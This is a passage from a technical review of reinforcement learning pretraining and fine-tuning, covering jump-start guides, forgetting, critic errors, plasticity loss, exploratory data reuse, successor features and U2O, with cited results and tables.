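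Combining Behavior Transfer with the pretrained encoder can also reduce the amount of rewarded experience needed. With only 16 copies of the game, the combination passed human level on Montezuma's Revenge in under 50 million rewarded frames, 1% of the usual budget.

### A guide that starts each episode

In Behavior Transfer, the guide may take over at any point in an episode. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* proposes an algorithm, JSRL, in which the guide controls the first *h* steps and the learner controls the rest. At the start of training, *h* covers the whole episode. It shrinks each time the guide and learner together reach a set score, until the learner plays the whole episode alone.

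The learner therefore masters the end of the task first. In the 20-step lock, one wrong action rules out any reward for the rest of the episode, so an agent acting at random needs about a million episodes to open it. If a guide brings the learner to the last step, the learner has to get only one action right, which takes two episodes on average. The guide then stops one step earlier, and the learner again has one new action to find. All 20 stages together take about 40 episodes.

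The proof behind JSRL requires a guide with good coverage, meaning one that visits the states that the best policy visits, even if it chooses poor actions there. The guide need not be able to open the lock by itself. Let *C* be the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, between how often the best policy is in a state at that step and how often the guide is. For a finite set of states, the remaining gap to the best policy is at most proportional to *C*/√*T*, where *T* is the amount of experience. Doubling *C* can therefore require four times as much experience. If the guide is in each necessary state at the right time in at least one episode out of 20, *C* is at most 20. If it never visits one of them, *C* is infinite and the proof gives no guarantee.

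The guides in the experiments learned from recorded data rather than through reward-free pretraining, so the results show how well the handover works, but not whether a policy trained for coverage would make a good guide. The table gives scores for a simulated ant in a medium-sized maze after 1 million further steps in the environment. IQL is an algorithm that learns from recorded data and can then continue learning in the environment.

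| Recorded transitions | IQL, fine-tuned | IQL with JSRL | IQL with JSRL, random handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 5.1 |
| 100,000 | 15.7 | 81.5 | 67.0 |
| 1 million | 92.4 | 93.1 | 86.3 |

JSRL helped most when the data were too limited for ordinary fine-tuning but still enough to produce a reasonable guide. With 1 million transitions, JSRL made no difference. The last column shows a version in which the handover came at a random step in each episode. It kept most of the benefit, which suggests that starting from good states matters more than the order in which the learner encounters them. On a door-opening task with the full dataset, JSRL scored 28.5, compared with 50.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

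A poor guide can do more harm in JSRL than in Behavior Transfer. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a guide that stands still in a small maze, which holds the learner back until the handover is complete. A guide trained for novelty may instead wander past the goal or end up far from it, and if the combined score never reaches the threshold, *h* never shrinks. Random handover avoids this because it has no threshold.

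### Learning when to withdraw the guide

Newer methods mostly try to improve on the schedule for withdrawing the guide. *FARL* (2026) uses one frozen policy to get partway through a task before a new learner takes over. The probability that the frozen policy helps starts at 50% and falls steadily, reaching zero after 80% of training. The learner then practises the whole task alone. Before each handover, a controller checks that the state is suitable and that at least a quarter of the episode remains. Every step the frozen policy takes counts towards the total number of steps, including those from failed attempts.

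In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) use a large pretrained model as the guide. It turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Early in training, the model occasionally suggests a movement but never controls the robot itself. An extra training term rewards the learner for moving in a similar direction, at any speed. The suggestions stop permanently once the task reward starts to improve steadily.

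Across nine versions of simulated manipulation tasks, the learner succeeded in 78% of attempts within a fixed number of steps, compared with 34% for PPO without a guide. When the learner had to match the size of the suggested movements as well as their direction, it succeeded in only 35%. Moroncelli and colleagues did not run JSRL for comparison. Their method takes extra computing time because the guide is a large model.

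Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare their method directly with JSRL in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They divide each episode into blocks of 100 steps and choose at random whether the guide or the learner controls each block. The agent learns the guide's share of the blocks along with its policy. The share rises if the guide's blocks collect clearly more reward than the learner's, and falls otherwise. A small penalty for using the guide ensures that this share falls once the learner has caught up. Without the penalty, the guide kept part of its share to the end on 13 of 25 robot tasks.

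On 34 tasks with 5 seeds each, the method needed a median of 5.1 million steps to reach 75% of the best score, compared with 5.8 million for JSRL and 11.9 million for PPO alone. JSRL may have been at a disadvantage because it was designed for algorithms that learn from stored experience, and Affinita and colleagues had to adapt it to PPO.

They also tested a guide that never reached the goal. The task was to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes, with a reward only at the far side, and the guide planned the shortest route as if the ice were not slippery. Learners trained with the new method kept the general route but learned to avoid the holes, and crossed in 98.5% of episodes. With JSRL they crossed in 28%, and with PPO alone they never left the start. Like the NGU policy on the altered Atari games, this guide was useful despite scoring badly. But its planner knew where the goal was,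 whereas a policy pretrained without a task can reach the goal only if it explores widely enough to find it.

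## What goes wrong when the task reward arrives

When Campos and colleagues fine-tuned their agent on the harder version of Hero, it lost the exploratory behaviour it needed to score more. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows that such forgetting is common and explains when to expect it. Fine-tuning can also fail because the critic's value estimates are wrong for the new task, or because the network has become slow to learn.

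### Near states and far states

Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task's states into those near the start, which the agent visits from the first episode, and those far from it, which the agent can reach only after learning to get past the near ones. Suppose a robot can already pick up an object and move it, but in a new task the object is in a closed drawer. While the robot practises opening the drawer, it never touches the object, and each update changes weights that it also needs for picking things up. By the time the robot can open the drawer, it has lost the ability to pick up and move the object.

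An agent with separate parameters for every state would not have this problem, but a network uses the same weights everywhere. Wołczyk and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a policy that has only two. An agent walks right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes *o* = −*c* on the way out and *o* = *c* on the way back, and moves right with probability

σ(wo + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

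Its pretraining covers only the way back. If *c* is 0.5 and both weights begin at 0, training the agent until it moves left 95% of the time gives *w* = −1.2 and *b* = −2.4. On the way out, it then moves right only 14% of the time. Each update that corrects this raises *b* and lowers *w* by half as much. Once the agent moves right 95% of the time on the way out, *w* is −3.12 and *b* is 1.44. Before it has made its first return journey in the task, its chance of moving left on the way back has therefore fallen to 53%, close to the 50% it had before pretraining.

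With *c* = 2, the two observations are easier to tell apart, and the same calculation gives the opposite result. The pretrained agent already moves right 86% of the time on the way out, and more practice there makes the return journey more reliable. In experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when *c* was small. Forgetting also increased with the distance to the apple, because the agent was less likely to reach it early in training.

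They call the problem a *state coverage gap* when the pretrained agent is competent only in the far states, and an *imperfect cloning gap* when it is a slightly flawed copy of an agent that can do the whole task. The copy may act well almost everywhere, but its errors add up. An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time gets through 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of episodes, and at 98% this falls to 13%. If mistakes stop the copy early, it trains mostly on near states, and correcting small faults there can destroy its skill in the far ones.

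### Four ways to keep the old behaviour

Wołczyk and colleagues tested four remedies, all of which leave the critic free to change.

| Remedy | What it adds to fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | A penalty for changing weights, larger for those that affect the pretrained policy's actions most |
| Behavioural cloning (BC) | A penalty for acting differently from the pretrained policy in stored states from pretraining |
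| Kickstarting | The same penalty in the states the agent is visiting now |
| Episodic memory | Old transitions that stay in the replay buffer throughout |

In the first test, a robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained agent always succeeded at the last two stages but had never practised the first two. Ordinary fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the agent's success rate on the final stage had fallen to 0. It later relearned that stage with a different solution, so pretraining had helped it little. With behavioural cloning (BC), the agent completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. Episodic memory came second and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) third. Each method was run at least 20 times.

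Resetting the last layer of the robot's actor and critic to random weights made the results worse. That layer already contained part of the solution, whereas Campos and colleagues' Atari agents usually did better when their final layers were left out.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent from the seventh room onwards, then had it play from the first room. They regularly tested it by placing it in Room 7. With ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate there dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the room by itself, but never returned to its original level. Behavioural cloning (BC) and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) both kept the success rate steady. BC also gave the best overall score, whereas EWC's score levelled off below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

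Researchers tested the imperfect cloning gap in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. They pretrained a policy on 115 billion transitions recorded from AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays the game. Unlike AutoAscend, the pretrained policy rarely left the first level.

| Agent | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 | – |
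| Trained from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with BC | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the agent lost nearly 90% of its pretrained score and ended up scoring lower than an agent trained from scratch. The comparison slightly favours the remedies, because Wołczyk and colleagues turned off the bonus for random actions only in the runs that used a remedy. That bonus may have contributed to the loss, but forgetting also occurred in the robot experiments, a very different setting.

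Kickstarting did best in NetHack because the pretrained policy chose good actions in the states the agent visited. It failed completely on the robot and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it held the agent to the pretrained policy's actions in states it had not been trained on. Behavioural cloning (BC) applies its penalty only in stored states, so the agent can still learn in states near the start of the task.

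The total score may not reveal this kind of forgetting, since its curve can look just like the one for training from scratch. Starting some test episodes in states far from the usual start shows it most clearly. If the agent has forgotten, its success rate in those episodes begins high, falls while it is still practising near the start, and recovers slowly after it reaches the far states in training.

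### What applies to agents pretrained for diversity

None of these agents had practised diverse behaviour for its own sake. The NetHack policy had imitated a skilled player, and the other two had learned later parts of the same task, with an added novelty reward in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent pretrained for coverage already visits both near and far states, so it starts without a state coverage gap. But its network shares weights in the same way, so if the task reward keeps it near the start, distant states disappear from its training data and it may forget how to reach them.

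Results from Montezuma's Revenge provide some evidence that agents can forget how to explore. The fine-tuned agents had never seen the first room in pretraining but left it quickly, so a general ability to explore had carried over. Later, the agent with BC visited a wider variety of rooms than the agent without it, which spent much of its time in Room 9.

The remedies are harder to apply to a covering policy. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that preserving a suboptimal policy can prevent improvement. A policy that spreads its visits evenly is suboptimal for almost any task, so a permanent penalty for departing from it would pull the agent away from the goal. A temporary penalty is more suitable. The one used for kickstarting in NetHack, for example, halved about every 35,000 training steps. Keeping a frozen copy of the policy as a guide avoids the conflict altogether.

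In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), agents pretrain on an intrinsic reward for achieving goals that a language model suggests. In the survival game Crafter, they lost useful behaviour early in fine-tuning. Lower learning rates, frozen early layers, rescaled rewards and less initial exploration only partly solved the problem. In Housekeep, a tidying environment where the suggested goals resembled the later task, performance dipped only slightly. The paper attributes the loss to the task's rewards differing from the intrinsic ones in size and frequency, which would make the pretrained critic's estimates wrong from the start.

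### A critic that misdirects the first updates

A critic can ruin a good policy even if the reward stays the same. In *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Luo, Kay and colleagues pretrained policies for four simulated robots on recorded data with TD3-BC, which keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones. They then fine-tuned the policies for 200,000 steps with TD3, the same algorithm without that restriction. On some datasets the score dropped sharply as soon as fine-tuning began, which they call policy collapse.

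They attribute the collapse to a critic that is too optimistic about unfamiliar situations. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 10, and the critic estimates 14 for an untried action that is really worth 2. The actor moves towards the untried action, and the return falls until new experience corrects the estimate.

Collapse was worse when the recorded data came from a single half-trained policy than when it included everything an agent had experienced up to that stage of training. The pretrained scores were similar, so the variety of the data probably explains the difference. This favours diverse pretraining, because a critic that has learned from both good and bad actions is less likely to overrate the bad ones.

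Keeping the restriction prevented collapse but slowed improvement. On the half cheetah with the less varied data, the normalised score rose from about 47 to 48.7 with the restriction and to 69.7 without it. Luo and colleagues' compromise, TD3-C, limits how far the policy can move from a slowly changing copy of itself. It reached 65.9 and was generally more stable, but it could still collapse when the replay buffer started full of old data. The critic then learned too little from new experience.

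Critics can also underestimate values. Some algorithms for recorded data deliberately give unfamiliar actions low values, and Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found that these low values spread. Suppose the next state is worth 10 but the critic estimates 2. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the training target for the current action is 1.98 instead of 9.9, so its estimated value falls too. On a simulated kitchen task, two algorithms dropped to a success rate of almost 0 when they trained only on new experience, and never recovered.

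The remedy is a short warm-up in which the frozen pretrained policy acts for 5,000 steps, so the earliest updates use experience from situations covered in pretraining. The agent then trains with an ordinary algorithm. Zhou and colleagues' version learned faster than existing methods, including those that kept the old data, though it also used ten critics and four updates per step.

In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested when a warm-up is enough by comparing fine-tuning methods in 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining algorithm. In 32 of these, the pretrained policy scored clearly higher than its training data. Methods that protected the policy did better in 24 of those 32, and a warm-up usually beat continued restrictions on the policy. In another 23, the policy scored clearly lower than the data, and methods that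 kept training on the data did better in 19. In one such case, the critic's estimates diverged after a warm-up but stayed stable when training included old data.

These critics had all trained on the later task's reward. After reward-free pretraining, the mismatch can be much larger. At γ = 0.99, an intrinsic reward of 2 per step leads to values near 200. If the task gives a reward of 1 at the goal and then ends, no true value exceeds 1. Even if each round of updates moved every estimate all the way to its target, a value of 200 would take about 530 rounds to fall below 1.

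The critic's errors do harm only when they differ between actions, because the actor only compares actions. For example, if the critic rates the way to a rarely visited room 5 points higher than the way to the goal, that difference outweighs any reward the task can offer. *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rescales the task reward to match the mean and spread of the intrinsic reward, which corrects the size of the critic's values but not its ranking of states. Liu and Abbeel suggest reinitialising the last layers of the actor and critic when the two rewards differ greatly in scale. Rajeswar and colleagues discard the critic.

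Discarding the pretrained critic may lose little even when the reward is the same. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* explains that this critic estimates returns under the pretrained policy, whereas the agent needs to know what a better policy could achieve. Critics for the two policies ranked actions differently even when the pretrained policy succeeded almost every time. The paper instead trains several policies on the same data and uses all of them to collect the first experience for a new critic. Their more varied actions improved fine-tuning by 26% on average compared with using a pretrained critic.

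A bad critic shows up in a learning curve as a sharp drop right after fine-tuning begins. Zhou and colleagues distinguish *unlearning*, where the score can recover, from *forgetting*, where it hardly does. Comparing the critic's estimates with the returns the agent receives shows whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### A network that has become slow to learn

An agent can also keep its pretrained behaviour but fail to improve on it if its network has lost plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents cycling through a series of Atari games gradually lost the ability to learn good policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) describes a simpler experiment, in which a network learned to predict the returns of policies saved at successive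 stages of one agent's training. Although these tasks were closely related, each took longer to learn than the one before, unless the network started again from new weights.

One possible cause is units that stop responding. A common type outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input becomes negative in every state, the output is always 0 and small changes to the unit's weights have no effect, so training no longer adjusts them. Abbas and colleagues observed fewer active units and smaller updates, and reduced the problem with units that also respond to negative inputs. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes another possible cause, growth in the weights. If the weights become ten times larger, an update of the same size is a tenth as large relative to them. Temporarily raising the learning rate can help. According to *AltNet*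 (2025), the precise cause remains unknown.

Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether longer pretraining makes the problem worse. They pretrained a simulated ant on recorded journeys through a maze for 250,000, 500,000, 1 million or 2 million updates. All four agents began fine-tuning with similar scores, but longer pretraining left fewer active units and led to smaller gains. The agents with 1 million or more updates hardly improved. A good score at the end of pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee a good starting point for fine-tuning. Longer training may also have changed the critic, so the loss of active units may not be the only cause of the smaller gains.

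Their remedy, REFIT, replaces only the actor. A new network learns to imitate the old policy while half of its units stay frozen at their random initial values. These units become trainable when training on the task begins. The table gives total normalised scores over six tasks, averaged over five runs, with the same pretrained critic each time.

| Actor at the start of fine-tuning | Total score |
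|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | 362.0 |
| New random weights | 401.6 |
| New network that imitates the old policy | 445.4 |
| The same, with half its units frozen during imitation | 471.7 |

Discarding the policy worked better than fine-tuning it, which suggests that the old weights themselves were an obstacle. Imitation helped further, so the behaviour was still worth keeping. With a different base algorithm, however, REFIT lowered the half cheetah's score from 65.3 to 51.1 on one dataset.

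Li and colleagues also found that a full restart can help, but mainly when pretraining has produced a poor policy. When the policy scored clearly below its pretraining data, resetting all the weights and learning from old and new data together beat fine-tuning on the same mixture in 13 of 23 cases. They judged policies only by task score, which may undervalue a policy pretrained for coverage, because such a policy can score badly and still make the goal easier to find.

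Reward-free pretraining might be especially damaging to a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning, because novelty rewards keep changing. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) attributes plasticity loss to such changes in what the network has to learn, which also occur in ordinary reinforcement learning. But long pretraining doesn't always leave a network unable to learn. After 16 billion frames of seeking novelty, the weights that Campos and colleagues copied, without the final layers, still helped in most Atari games.

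Plasticity loss depends on more than the length of training. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found that it was most pronounced early in training. Resetting the weights helped more as observations became noisier, but in the hardest noisy tasks an unstable critic caused more trouble than lost plasticity. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report that with PPO, the amount of randomness in the policy's actions also significantly affects plasticity loss.

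The learning curve typically starts at the pretrained score and then stays flat. This can happen because the pretrained weights are hard to train further, or because the agent never finds anything better to learn from. Training a new network on the same experience can separate the two explanations. If the new network improves and the old one does not, the experience was good enough and the problem is the old weights.

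### Language models that lose solutions they had

Large language models are also pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than training on example answers does, when both reach the same performance on the new task. Among the many policies that solve the task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model.

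Severe forgetting can still occur. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single subject and found that scores on individual tests of other abilities fell by up to 67%. The average over all tests stayed flat because some unrelated scores rose. Their remedy also constrains the model on inputs that don't have to resemble the abilities it should keep. It limited the largest drop to between 0.1% and 9.1%, while with every other method they tried, the score on at least one test fell by 36% or more.

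Models can even forget how to solve problems that remain in their training set. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied a standard procedure in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to the update. A problem the model always solves therefore stops influencing training, and later updates may change the model until it can no longer solve it. If its chance of success falls to 1%, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 8% of the time, so the problem still rarely influences training.

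To test whether this changing selection of problems causes forgetting, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from a reinforcement-learning run. They then trained two copies of the original model to reproduce these answers, showing one copy the answers in their original order and the other the same answers in random order. The copy trained in the original order forgot more in all six combinations of model and subject, and it was less accurate at the end of training in four of them.

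They measured forgetting separately from learning. For each problem, the *attained gain* is the rise from the initial success rate to the best one so far, and the *unrecovered loss* is the drop from that best rate to the current one. The overall improvement is the average attained gain minus the average unrecovered loss. Shen and colleagues then added replay, which stores correct answers and keeps training the model to reproduce them, especially for problems it has recently done poorly on. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

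| Problems and model | Training | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Single answer correct | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Standard | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 68.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | Standard | 15.1 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | Replay | 9.3 | 1.7 | 19.9 | 57.8 |
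| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 31.5 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Replay | 59.9 | 1.7 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

With standard training, the larger mathematics model lost 62% of what it had gained. With replay, it learned somewhat less but kept much more. On the number puzzles, standard training nearly stopped improving the model within 150 steps because almost no group contained both right and wrong answers. Replay let the model recover forgotten solutions, so it could learn from its answers again.

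A model can forget while its rate of correct single answers levels off or even rises. A better warning sign is a fall in the share of problems for which at least one of many answers is correct. In mathematics and programming, standard training reduced this share below the original model's. The share was higher with replay in all eight combinations Shen and colleagues tested. A penalty for departing from the original model was less reliable, since it protects only what that model could already do and also restricts useful changes. On the mathematics problems, the penalty left more of the loss unrecovered than replay did.

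## Pretraining from stored data

An agent can forget how to explore as its weights change, but the transitions it recorded while exploring stay the same. This is a reason to keep the exploratory data for a new agent to learn from, instead of keeping the policy that collected it.

### Relabelling an explorer's data

Lambert and colleagues call this procedure Explore2Offline. They had seven agents explore four simulated environments without a task. One agent acted at random, and four learned their policies from rewards for novelty or poor predictions. The other two used a learned model to plan routes to novel states.

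Each agent recorded 5 million transitions. Lambert and colleagues relabelled the transitions with the task reward and trained a new policy on them. For comparison, they trained another policy on 5 million transitions from an agent that had been learning the task itself. The table gives median scores over three runs, out of a maximum of 1,000. The sparse versions reward fewer states and restrict the starting positions.

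| Task | Random agent's data | Best explorer's data | Task-specific data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 943 | 978 | 986 |
| Catch a ball in a cup, sparse | 0 | 965 | 975 |
| Reacher, hard | 428 | 782 | 752 |
| Reacher, hard, sparse | 261 | 962 | 975 |
| Walker, stand | 298 | 627 | 993 |
| Walker, walk | 147 | 456 | 980 |

Except on the Walker, at least one explorer's data worked about as well as task-specific data. This comparison favours exploration because Lambert and colleagues picked the best explorer separately for each task. The explorer with the best average on the largest datasets, a novelty-seeking planner, reached only 411 on the sparse-reward Reacher task. Data from random actions often worked well on tasks where such actions earned a reward, but were useless for the sparse-reward catching task.

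In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected data with the eight methods from Laskin and colleagues' benchmark and a random policy, usually 1 million transitions each. They relabelled the data with rewards for several tasks and compared five learning algorithms. TD3 usually did best, although it has no safeguard against overrating actions that are missing from the data, which is the error that causes policy collapse. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data omit fewer actions and let the agent combine parts of different trajectories into a better one.

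The choice of algorithm may explain part of Lambert and colleagues' trouble with the Walker. They used CRR, which imitates the recorded actions that its critic rates highly. Yarats and colleagues nearly solved standing and walking with TD3, using a fifth as many transitions. CRR did worse than TD3 on their exploratory data. The two groups also used different explorers, which may also have contributed.

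### When diverse data beat task-specific data

Diverse data are most useful when the later task differs from the one an agent practised. Yarats and colleagues relabelled two datasets for standing, walking, running and flipping with the Walker. One was the replay buffer of an agent that had learned to stand, and the other was data that ProtoRL had collected without a task. Averaged over the four tasks, scores were 106% higher with ProtoRL's data than with the standing agent's. This comparison used TD3, which suits diverse data. TD3-BC, which stays close to the recorded actions, was the strongest algorithm on task-specific data, but that data failed to transfer to other tasks.

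Yarats and colleagues found that TD3 learned new tasks almost as well from a mixture of three-quarters task-specific data and one-quarter exploratory data as from exploratory data alone. Adding a novelty reward while the agent practised a task was less reliable. Data from an agent rewarded for both standing and novelty were good enough for learning to walk, but data from an agent rewarded for both running forwards and novelty did not help much with running backwards.

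Lambert and colleagues saw a similar pattern with goals. Data collected for one goal worked best for that goal but could become much less useful when the goal moved slightly. Exploratory data sometimes transferred better, though this varied between tasks.

Exploring too widely can also make the data less useful. On the Jaco arm, random data beat the data from all eight exploration methods because these methods moved the arm outside its workspace. Rajeswar and colleagues found the same problem when they fine-tuned policies on this arm.

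Longer exploration helps more reliably when the agent keeps the data than when it fine-tunes the final policy. Yarats and colleagues varied the size of the Walker dataset from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, and larger datasets generally gave better results with all nine data-collection methods. DIAYN, one of the weaker methods for fine-tuning, collected the best small datasets, while ICM collected the best large ones.

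These methods require a reward that the agent can calculate from stored transitions, which excludes some sparse rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) gives human feedback and electricity prices as examples of rewards that an agent may have to observe by acting.

### Choosing a policy with successor features

With relabelling, an agent learns no policy until it is given the task. It can instead learn many policies from the stored data beforehand, each suited to a different reward. Successor features provide a quick way to choose one of them.

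Suppose every state has a list of features φ(*s*), and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*). The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of the features it will encounter:

ψ(s, a) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

starting from state *s* and action *a*. The weights are the same at every step, so

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a).

An agent that has learned ψ for a policy can therefore calculate the policy's return under any reward of this kind without running the policy again. During pretraining, the agent draws many weight vectors *z* and trains one network to produce a good policy for each reward *z* · φ(*s*). For a new task, the agent estimates the task's weights by linear regression on some samples labelled with rewards, then runs the policy for those weights. Researchers call such a collection of policies a behavioural foundation model.

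For example, if three states have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and rewards of 2, −1 and 1, the weights (2, −1) reproduce the rewards exactly. If the third reward is 3 instead, no weights fit all three rewards, and the best fit is (2.67, −0.33).

| State | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
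| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.33 | −0.67 |

Every fitted reward is off by 0.67, which is enough to change the ranking. The fitted reward is highest in state 1, although the true reward is highest in state 3. If the agent can go to any state and stay there, it chooses state 1 and earns 2 per step instead of 3.

More samples from state 3 would not correct this. With *n* samples from state 3 for each sample from the other two, the second weight is −1/(1 + 2*n*), which is always negative, so state 1 always looks better.

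The agent already has a policy that correctly goes to state 3. It is the policy for weights (1, 1), which give fitted rewards of 1, 1 and 2. Regression doesn't select it because regression minimises the error in predicted rewards rather than comparing the returns of policies. Further learning can therefore help by searching the existing policies or by changing them.

Adding features reduces the problem but cannot remove it in a large environment. Forward-backward representations are a widely used way of learning successor features. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many features as there are state–action pairs. With fewer, the error in the estimated values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

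### Continuing online from the chosen policy

*Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Kim, Park and Levine, uses the chosen policy as a starting point for further learning. Their method, U2O, first trains a collection of policies on unlabelled data, mainly using HILP. HILP learns an encoder ξ that makes the distance between two encoded states match the number of steps between them. The reward for skill *z* has the same form as METRA's, but the agent learns from stored data instead of exploring. The change ξ(*s*′) − ξ(*s*) serves as the feature vector, so regression can find the skill that best matches a task.

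Kim and colleagues used 10,000 rewarded transitions, or 0.2% of the dataset, for this regression on the simulated bodies. For tasks with a known goal, they calculated the skill directly from the goal. They then held *z* fixed and kept training the policy and critic on a mix of stored and new transitions.

Before this last stage, U2O rescales dense task rewards to match the intrinsic ones. Without rescaling, performance dropped at the start of online learning, and final scores were substantially lower on the Walker and half cheetah running tasks. Rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the agent cannot end an episode early. Kim and colleagues did not rescale sparse rewards.

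Tests of U2O covered nine environments, including four simulated bodies, large ant mazes, a robot kitchen and a robot hand, and compared it with two baselines. One baseline pretrained on the same data with the task reward. The other trained from scratch with the stored data in its replay buffer, so comparing U2O with it better tests whether pretraining adds anything beyond access to the data. All three methods used the same learning algorithm in each environment. Over 8 runs, U2O generally did better than both baselines, although its pretraining used no task reward. On each simulated body, one model pretrained with U2O served four tasks and matched or outperformed models pretrained separately for each task.

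Kim and colleagues also compared U2O with specialised methods. Arrows in the table show normalised scores before and after online learning. IQL and Cal-QL pretrain on the task reward, while RLPD starts from scratch with stored data.

| Task | U2O | IQL | Cal-QL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ant maze, diverse data | 22 → 54 | 13 → 29 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Largest ant maze, play data | 17 → 58 | 17 → 29 | 15 → 13 | 0 → 0 |
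| Large ant maze, diverse data | 11 → 95 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 | 0 → 94 |
| Large ant maze, play data | 14 → 88 | 41 → 51 | 26 → 90 | 0 → 81 |
| Kitchen, partial data | 48 → 75 | 40 → 60 | 67 → 79 | – |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 48 → 74 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 | – |

IQL is the closest comparison, because U2O uses the same algorithm on these tasks. In the large maze with diverse data, U2O began well behind IQL but finished well ahead, so its lower initial score did not mean a worse starting point for learning. U2O clearly outperformed all three methods in the largest maze, but in the smaller one, RLPD almost matched its score without pretraining when the data were diverse. Many baseline scores come from earlier papers, so differences in implementation may also affect the comparison.

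The advantage over task-specific pretraining nearly disappeared when the stored data consisted only of expert runs through the maze. Such data contain few other behaviours to learn from, and the runs already suit the task.

### Feature collapse

Kim and colleagues attribute U2O's success mainly to the features inside its critic. The critic's last layer computes Q(*s*, *a*) = *w* · ζ(*s*, *a*), where ζ is the output of the layer before it. If ζ is the same for two situations, no choice of *w* can give them different values, so the network must change its earlier layers to tell them apart. Features that have become too similar in this way are said to have collapsed.

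Kim and colleagues measured collapse with the dot product of ζ at consecutive steps, which is high when collapse occurs. This dot product was lower after pretraining on many intrinsic rewards than after pretraining on the task reward in all four environments they examined. Training a critic to evaluate many skills probably favours more distinct representations of different situations.

The dot product is an imperfect measure of collapse because it also depends on the length of the feature vectors. Two copies of the vector (3, 0) have a dot product of 9, while two copies of (1, 0) have a dot product of 1, although both pairs have collapsed completely. In *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead counted how many independent directions an encoder's outputs occupy. They found that this number affected how well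 pretrained encoders worked on later Atari tasks.

Kim and colleagues' other experiments give more direct evidence that the critic matters. In the large maze with diverse data, agents starting from U2O's pretrained critic scored 94.5, while those with a new critic built on the HILP encoder alone scored 5.5. On the Walker and in an ant maze, copying either the critic or the policy helped, but copying the critic helped more.

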